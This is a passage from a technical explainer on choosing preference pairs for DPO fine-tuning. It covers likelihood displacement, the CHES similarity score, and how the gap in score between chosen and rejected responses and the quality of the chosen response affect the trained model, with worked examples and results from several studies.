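The margin here is the difference between the two log-probabilities, without the factor β. It rises in every row, so a single pair still doesn't conflict with itself. But the first three rows raise it equally, so the DPO loss can't distinguish between them. In the second row both responses become less likely. In the third both become more likely, which is a problem if the rejected response is dangerous. When Yuan and colleagues trained models on summaries of Reddit posts, both log-probabilities tended to rise with Mistral 7B and to fall with Llama-3 8B.

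The chosen response loses probability when g⁺·g⁻ is greater than ‖g⁺‖². Dividing both sides by ‖g⁺‖‖g⁻‖ shows that this happens when the cosine between the two gradients is greater than ‖g⁺‖ / ‖g⁻‖. A cosine can't exceed 1, so however similar the two responses are, the chosen one can lose probability only if the rejected gradient is longer. Yuan and colleagues found that it often is. One likely reason is that tokens with low probabilities tend to have larger gradients, and training keeps making the rejected response less probable.

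The last row of the table represents two near-copies. The step hardly changes either log-probability, but the chosen response's falls by 5 units for every unit of margin gained, compared with 0.5 in the second row. If the gradients stayed the same, reaching a given margin would therefore lower it ten times as much as in the second row. If g⁻ were (0.9, 0.1), both log-probabilities would rise, again by about 5 units per unit of margin. Similarity therefore magnifies the movement that the two responses share, and the relative lengths of their gradients determine its direction. Real gradients change during training, so these ratios are only a guide.

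### Shared words after the difference

The position of the difference also matters. Suppose the chosen response is "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected one is the same except that it starts with "Negative". DPO raises the probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative". The model processes these two contexts in almost the same way, so the two opposing updates act on nearly the same parameters.

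Suppose "sentiment" has a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative". The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit (the raw score the model converts into a probability) is 1 minus the probability. The chosen response therefore pushes the logit up by 0.1, and the rejected one pushes it down by 0.2. If the model treated the two contexts as identical, the net push would be 0.1 downward.

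Yuan and colleagues prove a general version of this for two responses that differ in one token. To a first approximation, the probabilities of the tokens before the difference don't change, the chosen token at the difference becomes more likely, and every shared token after it becomes less likely. In the example, if one other word has all the remaining probability, each shared word lowers the chosen response's log-probability by about 0.02 units. The differing word raises it by 1 unit if "Positive" and "Negative" start out equally likely, so 50 such shared words would cancel the gain.

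The proof assumes that the model assigns a higher probability to the shared words after the chosen token than after the rejected one, which may not be true of every pair. The assumption comes from Pal and colleagues, who had already observed in 2024 that chosen responses become less likely during DPO when the two responses differ by only a few edits.

To test the prediction, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an old and very small model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen response became more likely. When they were "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", the chosen response became less likely, and its probability fell further when both responses also included "based on my judgement". The cosine between the two responses' gradients was negative for single words and positive for longer responses, where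 it increased with the number of shared words.

The inner-product condition was less accurate than this ordering suggests. With both the short and the long endings, the inner product stayed below the threshold, so the chosen response should have gained probability, but it lost some. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation, which treats each step as very small, is too loose. Their formula helps explain which pairs are riskier, but the threshold isn't a reliable test.

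### How preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

Razin and colleagues found severe displacement in an even simpler setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They ran one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

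| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | None listed |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | None listed |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

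The largest fall in the chosen token's probability was harmless. It occurred when Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", and most of the notable gains went to other forms of the same word, such as lower-case "yes". The harmful shifts happened when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings. Training used only one prompt and one pair, so contradictory labels or competition with other examples can't have been the cause.

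This happens because of how a model chooses its next token. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, h. Every token z in the vocabulary also has a list of numbers, called an unembedding, W_z, and the token's score, or logit, is the inner product of h and W_z. Razin and colleagues show that changing h to favour y⁺ over y⁻ moves it in the direction W_y⁺ − W_y⁻. A token's logit rises most if its unembedding points in that direction.

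Suppose each word's unembedding has just two numbers, and the first represents how negative the word is. Let "No" be (1, 1), "Never" be (2, 1) and "Yes" be (−1, 1). Then "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 0), which points away from negativity. Adding this to h has the following effect.

| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Never | −2 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
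| Yes | +1 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

The training succeeded by DPO's standard, because "No" went from 3 to about 8 times as likely as "Never". But the most likely answer is now "Yes". The negative meaning the two responses shared cancelled out, so the model could learn only that the better answer was less negative.

Short responses are not automatically safe, even though one of Yuan and colleagues' theorems implies that the chosen response always gains probability when both responses are single tokens. The theorem assumes that only the model's last layer changes and that the model starts with its probability spread evenly over a set of tokens. Razin and colleagues let the hidden embeddings change too, which is closer to how people train real models.

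### Measuring similarity inside the model

Longer responses have a hidden embedding for every token. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

CHES has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition for the chosen response to fall, with sums of hidden embeddings in place of gradients. It simplifies a formula that gives each pair of tokens its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that most of the coefficients were positive in practice and set them all to 1, so computing CHES takes only one pass of the model over the data and no training.

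A pair of different responses can have a higher CHES score than a nearly identical pair. If H⁺ and H⁻ are both (1, 0), the score is 0. If H⁻ is (2, 1) instead, the score is 1. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the second pair changes the score to −3, but wouldn't change their edit distance or cosine similarity. The riskiest pairs are those where H⁻ points the same way as H⁺ and is longer.

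Length has a large effect on the CHES score because the hidden embeddings of different responses tend to have positive inner products. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of these inner products were positive for responses to UltraFeedback prompts. In the extreme case where every hidden embedding is the same vector of length 1, a 100-token chosen response and a 150-token rejected one have a CHES score of 100 × 150 − 100² = 5,000, and swapping them gives −7,500. Keeping only pairs with low scores would therefore mostly select pairs with a longer chosen response, and the model would learn to write longer responses. To avoid this, Razin and colleagues filtered data with a length-normalised version of the score.

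To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took five sets of 512 from across the ranking, and trained a separate model on each set. For every model tested, sets with higher scores led to a larger fall in the log-probability of the chosen responses, while sets with the lowest scores made the chosen responses more likely. They got similar results on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm.

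They repeated the experiment with two other measures, normalised edit distance and the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. Neither predicted displacement. In nearly all of those sets the chosen responses gained probability, even when the pairs were close in wording. This shows that edit distance is a poor warning sign in ordinary data. It doesn't rule out Pal and colleagues' explanation for pairs that differ by a token or two, since even the closest pairs in a general chat dataset may differ by much more than that.

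### Training on refusals that produced fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models better at refusing unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each prompt from the model itself and used a judge model to label each one as a refusal or not. A refusal always beat a non-refusal. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model picked the winner.

During DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Training had no competing objective, such as helpfulness, that could explain these drops.

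Both models already refused most of the requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. These pairs are longer versions of "No" over "Never". Training on them moves probability away from one refusal, and some of it goes to compliance instead of the other refusal. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals wasn't the cause. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, the refusal rate fell in both cases.

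Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the fall in refusal rates. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly rewards making the chosen response more likely, also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

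Filtering also means much less training, which could explain why the models deteriorated less, but not why they improved. It is unclear how much of the improvement needed CHES. Pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply tended to have higher CHES scores, so a dataset builder with good labels might do as well by dropping all such pairs. That would be easier to explain and wouldn't depend on the model's hidden embeddings.

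### Displacement that doesn't come from the pair

A chosen response can also lose probability because of other pairs. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that one training step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one. But when they took one step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses lost probability. The researchers attribute this to similarities in meaning between responses in different pairs.

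This can happen because every other pair also changes a chosen response's log-probability, by an amount proportional to g⁺·g_j⁺ − g⁺·g_j⁻, where g_j⁺ and g_j⁻ are that other pair's two gradients. If the inner products are 0.2 and 0.3, the effect is −0.1, but 1,000 such pairs add up to −100, which could easily outweigh the gain from the response's own pair. Making the two responses in each pair less alike would not necessarily help, because rejected responses in other pairs could still resemble the chosen response.

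In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) blame the DPO loss, because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. They trace the problem to an incomplete regulariser, the part of the loss that should keep the policy near the reference model, and argue that embedding similarity does not capture this underlying fault.

These explanations are compatible. The loss allows the probabilities of both responses to fall, and the data helps determine whether they do and by how much. Changing the loss can also help. In one experiment in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 36% of the chosen responses that lost probability in DPO's first epoch kept losing it through the fourth, compared with less than 2% with a modified loss.

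The lost probability doesn't always go to responses related to the pair. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a "squeezing" effect in Pythia-410M, a small model trained on Anthropic's dialogues, in which probability moved from both responses to outputs that were already highly probable. A model that starts repeating phrases it already used often may be showing this effect after DPO.

### Tool calls that differ in one parameter

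Preference pairs for tool use can be nearly identical. When a language model calls a piece of software, it has to write the tool's name and parameters exactly, and one wrong value can make the call fail. In *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) took correct calls and had a model insert a typical mistake into each.

One of their prompts asks for the area of a hexagon and the four largest numbers in a list. The correct answer calls one tool for each task. The rejected answer is identical except that it also gives the area tool the parameter "n": 4, which belongs only in the other call. By the standards of similarity matching, this is an excellent pair because the two answers differ only in the error.

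Cui and colleagues report that DPO failed on these pairs. The gradient became very small, and the correct calls lost probability along with the incorrect ones. The error's position fits Yuan and colleagues' theorem, since the whole second call follows the error and is the same in both responses.

The vanishing gradient is harder to interpret. DPO's gradient is small if the two responses have nearly the same gradient, or if the model has already learned the pairs, so that their weights in the gradient are close to zero. The loss stays near 0.693 in the first case and approaches zero in the second. The gradient can't have been negligible throughout, because the log-probabilities moved.

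Cui and colleagues switched to KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which labels each response as good or bad instead of comparing the two. After KTO training on the same kind of errors, Llama-3.1-8B's average score for choosing both the right tool and the right parameters rose from 64.7 to 73.4. But Cui and colleagues report no benchmark score for DPO, so the only evidence that it failed is the training curves. A model can call tools more accurately even while the exact wording of its training examples becomes less likely, for instance if it writes the same call with different spacing.

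### Do dissimilar pairs train better models?

In *REAL*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that dissimilar pairs work better, for a reason that has little to do with gradients. They embedded each response without its prompt by averaging the model's last hidden states over all the tokens, then measured the cosine similarity between the two responses in each pair. They sorted Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data by this similarity and trained one model on the more similar half, one on the less similar half and one on a random half.

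The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of the same model before DPO.

| Training pairs | Phi-1.5, harmless | Pythia-2.8B, harmless | Llama-2-7B, harmless | Phi-1.5, helpful | Pythia-2.8B, helpful | Llama-2-7B, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 54% | 64% | 67% | 71% | 71% | 76% |
| More similar half | 53% | 65% | 66% | 72% | 66% | 78% |
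| Less similar half | 55% | 69% | 72% | 76% | 72% | 80% |

The less similar half won all six comparisons with the more similar half, by an average of 4 percentage points. Each figure comes from only 100 prompts, with a standard error of 4.2 to 4.5 points, so no single gap is convincing. (The paper gives the 90% margin of error as 0.0074, but the standard errors imply about 0.07, or 7 points.) The consistent direction is better evidence, although the six comparisons aren't independent because the models shared training data.

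Zhang and colleagues also conclude that similar pairs harm performance, but the win rates don't really support this. Training on the more similar half of the pairs beat training on the random half in three of the six comparisons and was only half a point worse on average. It did produce smaller DPO margins on test pairs, but a larger margin doesn't necessarily mean better answers.

Another experiment used Reddit posts with three or four human replies each, which allowed a choice of which replies to pair. For Llama-2-7B, pairing the most similar replies gave an average test margin of 2.85, pairing random ones gave 3.18 and pairing the least similar ones gave 3.28. The highest margin, 3.65, came from sorting the replies to each post into two clusters and pairing the reply nearest the centre of each. With three replies, this method produces a mixture of the least similar pairs and random ones.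 The model trained on the least similar pairs lost to its starting version more often than the other models did, so making pairs as different as possible wasn't clearly the best policy.

Zhang and colleagues think dissimilar pairs help because people label them more reliably. They had GPT-4 relabel 200 pairs from each group, and it agreed with the original labels less often for similar pairs. This makes sense, since two nearly equivalent answers are hard to rank. They also cite earlier estimates that 30–40% of the labels in human preference data are wrong or ambiguous.

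Less similar responses probably also differ more in quality, so their advantage could come from a larger score margin. A good test would be to relabel the similar pairs carefully and train on them again. If they then worked as well as the less similar pairs, unreliable labels were the problem. If they didn't, the cause would more likely be their small differences in quality or the way DPO handles similar responses.

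### When is a pair too close?

The arguments for and against close pairs are partly about different kinds of similarity. Razin and colleagues tested this directly and found that CHES predicted displacement but edit distance did not. Molecules matched on structure can share a scaffold while their SMILES strings look quite different, because there are many valid ways to write the same molecule. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) links pairs with close ratings to displacement, but two responses can have the same rating and almost no words in common.

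The studies' results also conflict less once the distance between responses is measured. When Huang and Goyal chose pairs by DCRM, they reduced the distance between responses that were typically hundreds of token edits apart. Cui and colleagues' responses differed by a single parameter. Both results are consistent with the conjecture that moderately similar pairs work best, because very different responses introduce unrelated differences and nearly identical ones cause displacement. Testing this would require a series of datasets, from one-token changes to completely different texts, with the same score margins and equally reliable labels.

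Where the two responses differ may explain another apparent contradiction. Step-DPO's paired solutions are identical up to the first error, and training on them improved mathematical accuracy. By Yuan and colleagues' theorem, almost all the harm comes from a shared ending rather than a shared beginning. Their sentiment experiment tested different lengths of ending, but it didn't compare a shared beginning with an equally long shared ending. Until someone makes that comparison, a cautious builder could cut both responses off soon after the error, provided the shortened text still makes sense as a response.

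MCCE matches each molecule with its parents, not with the other molecule in the pair, so the two responses can be near-copies but need not be. The idea that prompt matching avoids displacement is therefore also conjecture, and the fall in the share of valid molecules is a reason to check it. A builder could cap the similarity between the two responses, or compute CHES for the matched pairs and drop those with the highest scores.

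Label reliability may matter as much as any of this. A program that tests code or scores molecules can rank two nearly identical responses consistently, but a person choosing between two polite refusals may be guessing. Close pairs should therefore be more useful for tasks with an exact checker, if displacement doesn't undo the benefit. Clear labels don't always prevent displacement. The labels in Cui and colleagues' tool-call data were about as clear as labels can be, and the correct calls still became less likely.

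## Setting the gap in score between chosen and rejected

Builders often require a minimum score margin between the chosen and rejected responses to guard against bad labels. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how wide it should be. Wide margins helped in some and did a lot of damage in others, and in one set of experiments the width hardly mattered. Much of the disagreement comes from other differences that came with the wider margin, because a builder can widen it by picking a better chosen response, a worse rejected one, or a different prompt.

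### What a wider margin buys and costs

Suppose a judge scores responses out of 10, and its error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 1 point. If all true differences were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the label is right depends on the margin as follows.

| Score margin | Chance that the label is right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 98% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

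Nearly all of the gain in reliability comes from the first 2 points of the gap in score. A wider gap also gives a stronger contrast, since DPO can learn little about quality from two responses that are almost equally good.

The most obvious drawback of requiring a minimum gap is that it discards data. Suppose a builder samples four responses per prompt and requires a gap of at least 2 points between the best and the worst. If the scores for each prompt are normally distributed, about 90% of prompts pass when the standard deviation is 2, about half when it is 1, and only about 2% when it is 0.5. The rule therefore keeps prompts on which the model is erratic and drops those on which it is consistent, even if its responses are all mediocre.

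Wide margins also favour easy pairs. The policy soon learns to rank a very poor response below a good one, and the pair then contributes little to training. The surest way to get a very wide margin is to sample many responses and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, but these may be outliers.

### Why best-versus-worst pairing stops improving

Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of sampling more and more responses. They used UltraFeedback prompts, scored the responses with ArmoRM and paired the best with the worst. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 23.75% before DPO. The middle column is the expected gap between the best and worst scores if all the scores were normally distributed.

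| Responses per prompt | Expected gap, in standard deviations | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 31.86 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 45.23 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 46.88 |
| 60 | 4.6 | 42.98 |
| 200 | 5.5 | 43.11 |
| 400 | 5.9 | 42.01 |

Increasing the number of samples from two to five helped a lot, but increasing it from 20 to 400 took 20 times as much compute for sampling and made the model worse. Of the other three models, one fluctuated, one declined, and one improved slightly before declining.

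To find out which end of the score distribution caused the problem, Xiao and colleagues picked seven responses to each prompt. These were the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ, where μ is the mean score and σ is the standard deviation. They trained each of the four models on each of the 21 possible pairings, 84 runs in all, with 200 samples per prompt. They repeated 11 of the pairings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt and got these win rates.

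| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.01 | 39.35 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| μ − σ | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| μ | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| μ + σ | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.42 | – |

Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the rejected response near μ − 2σ. But when the chosen response is the highest-scoring one, a rejected response two standard deviations below average gives about the same win rate as an average one. The three win rates in that range are within a point of each other, and AlpacaEval's standard error is up to about 1.8 points. Win rates drop much more when the rejected response is either nearly as good as the chosen one or the worst of 400.

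The size of the margin can't explain why training does worse when the rejected response is the lowest-scoring one. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of 400 is about 3σ above the mean and the lowest about 3σ below. Pairing the highest with μ − 2σ therefore gives a margin of about 5σ, and so does pairing μ + 2σ with the lowest. The first pairing reached 49.09% and the second only 39.35%, so something must be wrong with the lowest-scoring responses themselves. In 400 attempts a model may well produce one answer that breaks off, repeats itself or switches language, and learning to avoid such faults teaches it very little. This is a guess, but a builder could check it by reading 50 of the lowest-scoring responses.

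Xiao and colleagues explain their result by overfitting. The best-versus-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss of the six datasets they tracked but did not produce the best model, which fits the idea that these pairs are too easy. It is also a reason not to choose a dataset by its training loss. Their theoretical argument, that a wide gap in scores saturates the DPO loss, is weaker because they put the reward model's scores into the loss where the implicit rewards belong. Even if that substitution were valid, ArmoRM's margins would be far too small to saturate the loss.

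They also tried extending the range to μ − 3σ and μ − 4σ and found no real difference from using the lowest score. This is almost inevitable, because with 200 normally distributed scores per prompt, about three-quarters of prompts have no response below μ − 3σ, so the response closest to that point is the lowest-scoring one.

### The rule applied to twenty scores

Suppose a judge gives 20 responses to one prompt these scores out of 10:

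1.0, 4.4, 5.2, 5.6, 5.9, 6.1, 6.3, 6.5, 6.6, 6.8, 6.9, 7.1, 7.2, 7.4, 7.5, 7.7, 7.9, 8.2, 8.5, 9.2

The scores have a mean of 6.6 and a standard deviation of 1.70. Pairing the best response with the worst gives scores of 9.2 and 1.0, a margin of 8.2. Under the new rule, the target score for the rejected response is 6.6 − 2 × 1.70 = 3.2. The closest score is 4.4, so the rule pairs 9.2 with 4.4, a margin of 4.8. The response that scored 1.0, which might have stopped after half a sentence, is not used.

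The score closest to μ + 2σ, which is 10.0, is 9.2, also the highest score. With only 20 samples, aiming for μ + 2σ often selects the same response as taking the maximum.

When there are too few samples to estimate μ and σ well, Xiao and colleagues draw five responses at random and reject the lowest, while still choosing the highest of the whole sample. They describe this as a proxy for μ − 2σ, but the lowest of five normally distributed scores is on average only 1.16σ below the mean, so the shortcut is closer to μ − σ. The discrepancy matters little because the results for μ − σ and μ − 2σ were so similar. In the example, the shortcut would typically reject a response with a score of about 5.2. It would still reject the response scoring 1.0 a quarter of the time, because it draws five of the 20 responses. With 200 samples and one such outlier, the chance falls to 2.5%.

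The shortcut steadily improved all the models as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. The gains were smaller than some of the comparisons suggest. With 400 samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1% under the new rule, against 42.0% in Xiao and colleagues' own best-versus-worst run. But an earlier group had reported 48.2% for ordinary DPO on the same model with only five samples. A builder who samples four or five responses can keep pairing the best with the worst, since the worst of so few rarely has an extreme score.

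### Moderate margins, high scores and steady prompts

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied margins in *AIR*, using responses from the model they were training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned on the Tülu 3 data, and from other open models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored each response from 0 to 9. They then trained on three datasets of similar size, containing pairs with a margin of 1, of 2 or 3, and of 4 or more, and averaged the results over several benchmarks on a 100-point scale.

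Margins of 2 or 3 did best, beating a margin of 1 by 1.29 points on average and margins of 4 or more by 5.42. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, they beat the widest margins by 11.8 points but a margin of 1 by only 0.2. In this experiment, then, a margin that was too wide lowered scores much more than one that was slightly too narrow.

These results are harder to interpret than the previous ones because the prompts differ between groups. A prompt can produce a pair with a margin of 4 only if some response to it scored badly, and prompts like that may be vague, unusually hard or otherwise odd. By contrast, Xiao and colleagues used the same prompts, and often the same chosen responses, throughout.

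In another experiment, He and colleagues scored five responses to each prompt and calculated the variance of the scores. Training on prompts with a variance of 1.5 or less worked better than training on prompts with higher variance, by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. The low-variance prompts also worked better than prompts that two language models had rated as high quality, by 2.2 points on average. He and colleagues suggest that low-variance prompts force the model to learn subtle distinctions.

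However, limiting the variance also largely limits the margin. If two of five scores differ by g, the variance is smallest when the other three lie halfway between them, which makes it g² / 10. A gap of 4 therefore requires a variance of at least 1.6, so it can't occur in prompts with a variance of 1.5 or less. In He and colleagues' high-variance group, where the variance is above 3, a similar calculation shows that the best and worst of the five whole-number scores must differ by at least 4. The two experiments thus partly measure the same thing, and neither can show whether the wide margins or the high-variance prompts did the harm.

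The absolute level of the scores had a bigger effect than the gap between them, so a pair scored 9 and 7 is much better for training than one scored 5 and 3. He and colleagues kept the mix of gaps the same and varied the score of the chosen response. Pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 beat those where it scored 6 or less by 9.35 points on average, and by 17.1 on Arena-Hard.

Finally, they applied their rules one after another, with 14,000 pairs each time.

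| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 34.03 |
| Judge compares responses two at a time | 40.37 |
| Judge scores each response alone | 42.15 |
| + margins of 2 or 3 | 42.60 |
| + high chosen scores | 43.96 |
| + pairs that mix the model's own responses with others' | 44.61 |
| + low-variance prompts | 45.68 |

The margin rule added 0.45 points, the least of any step, and the rule on chosen scores added 1.36. Using low-variance prompts still added 1.07 points after the margin rule had removed the widest gaps, which suggests that low variance has some value of its own. The order of the steps affects how much each one seems to contribute, so these figures are only a rough guide.

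The second step, choosing how the judge produces the scores, improved results more than the margin rule did. Scoring each response alone, once and with no randomness, also beat averaging five randomised scores by 1.9 points. This is surprising, because averaging should reduce noise. He and colleagues think that random sampling added noise of its own, but an unrandomised score can still be wrong even though it comes out the same every time. Until someone explains the result, a builder would do well to test the judge's scoring method on a small run before fine-tuning the margin.

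### Is it the margin or the chosen response?

Sampling more responses and pairing the best with the worst widens the gap in score, partly because the chosen response gets better. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* separates the two effects and finds that the quality of the chosen response matters far more than the size of the gap.

The theoretical part asks which policy would minimise the DPO loss exactly. For one prompt, let p⁺(y) be the share of chosen responses that are y, and p⁻(y) the share of rejected ones. If the builder draws the two sides of each pair independently, the best policy is

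π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × [p⁺(y) / p⁻(y)]^(1/β)

DPO raises the probability of whatever appears more often among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, even if the preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose there are four possible answers (excellent, good, poor and awful), and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.25. The table shows the resulting policy when β is 1, and each set of four numbers lists the answers' probabilities in that order.

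| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Final probability of "excellent" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.38, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.60, 0.20 | 61% |
| 0.60, 0.38, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 | 61% |
| 0.20, 0.78, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.60, 0.20 | 20% |
| 0.60, 0.38, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.18, 0.60, 0.20 | 93% |

In the second row, the rejected responses are much worse than in the first, and the score margin is wider, but the policy hardly changes. Poor and awful answers were already rare among the chosen responses, so the policy avoids both whichever kind is rejected. In the third row, the chosen responses are worse, and so is the policy. The paper's main argument is that the quality of the chosen responses affects the policy more than the score margin does.

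The last row shows its limit. The builder rejects good answers more often and excellent ones less often, and the policy becomes much better at telling the two apart. Whether a rejected response is useful therefore depends on what the model might otherwise write, and there is no point in training it to avoid awful answers it would never write.

β is often 0.1, which would raise the ratio to the tenth power and give a policy too extreme for a normal run to reach, so the formula is more useful for showing which way training pushes the policy than where it ends up. According to a related theorem in the paper, a good response can't become more likely if it never appears in the data, but this holds only if the model can adjust each response separately. In Razin and colleagues' experiment with the pair "No" and "Never", training made "Yes" more likely, although it was neither of the two responses.

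The researchers tested the idea on the same fine-tuned Tülu 3 model that He and colleagues used. They collected five responses from several sources for each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them using a Skywork reward model, whose scores can be negative. The win rates are length-controlled AlpacaEval results, averaged over three runs. Before DPO, the model's win rate was 12.7%.

| Chosen / rejected | Average chosen score | Average margin | Win rate (%) |
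|---|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | −0.93 | 7.61 | 36.5 |
| Best / low | −0.93 | 3.97 | 34.5 |
| Best / medium | −0.93 | 3.25 | 34.2 |
| Best / high | −0.93 | 2.29 | 33.6 |
| High / worst | −3.22 | 5.32 | 30.9 |
| Medium / worst | −4.18 | 4.36 | 26.7 |
| Low / worst | −4.90 | 3.64 | 25.8 |

More than tripling the margin added 2.9 points when the best response was used as chosen, while improving the chosen response added 10.7 points when the worst was used as rejected. Pairing the best response with the runner-up gave the smallest margin in the table, but it still outperformed every pairing that used a lesser chosen response.

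Another comparison shows why wide margins can look so useful. All four of these datasets also come from UltraFeedback.

| Average chosen score | Average margin | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |

From the last row to the first, the margin grows by 2.2 and the win rate by 4.6 points. The chosen score rises too, although the paper presents the gain as the effect of the margin at constant chosen quality. When the chosen responses are identical, a wider margin adds 1.4 points in the top two rows and 0.8 in the bottom two, which may be just noise. Most of the 4.6 points must therefore come from the better chosen responses.

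These results don't show that any rejected response will do. The worst of five responses, mostly from competent models, is much better than the worst of 400, which Xiao and colleagues' experiment shows can make a poor rejected response. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* also cites Khaki and colleagues, who found that pairing the best response with a random one did about as well as pairing it with the worst. That fits the middle of Xiao and colleagues' results, where performance varied little.

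A more serious limitation is that the best responses often came from models other than the one being trained, so simply imitating them would help. Supervised fine-tuning on only the best responses gave a win rate of 35.8%, almost as high as the 36.5% from DPO. DPO had a clearer lead on other benchmarks, such as following precise instructions, where it scored 77.4% against 74.1% for fine-tuning.

A model has less to gain from imitating chosen responses that it generated itself. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, trained models to rewrite people's self-critical explanations of events more constructively, using chosen and rejected rewrites that the model itself had generated. On three of their four measures of quality, DPO's gains were three to five times those of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen rewrites alone. On the fourth, coherence, fine-tuning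 made the model worse. Most of the improvement there came from the contrast with a rejected response, so the claim that the quality of the chosen responses matters most is safest for data from stronger models.

### Public datasets with negative margins

In an existing dataset, some of the margins may have the wrong sign, meaning that the rejected response scores higher than the chosen one. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored the responses in five public preference datasets with a reward model. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the reward model contradicted the label in 20–30% of pairs. The fifth, which contains only code, had fewer contradictions, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easier to spot.

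A reward model can disagree with 20–30% of the labels without that many being wrong, because reward models also make mistakes. If the reward model is right with probability a, the labels with probability b, and their errors are independent, the two agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). With 75% agreement and a reward model that is right 85% of the time, about 14% of the labels are wrong. If the reward model is right only 75% of the time, every label could be correct. Djuhera and colleagues got similar results with a second reward model, but the two models may share biases.

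Removing the contradictory pairs was useful, whatever the true error rate. Djuhera and colleagues built a mixture called UltraMix from all five datasets. They kept pairs in which the chosen response outscored the rejected one and the prompt was well written and not trivially easy. They also dropped pairs whose chosen response scored in the bottom quarter of its dataset (for code, they kept only the top fifth). Removing duplicates left 170,000 pairs, and they later added 17,000 on mathematics and code and 3,000 on reasoning and general information. The table shows averages over 14 benchmarks.

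| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO, the best of the five | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix without the reward filter | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| First version, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| Final version, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |

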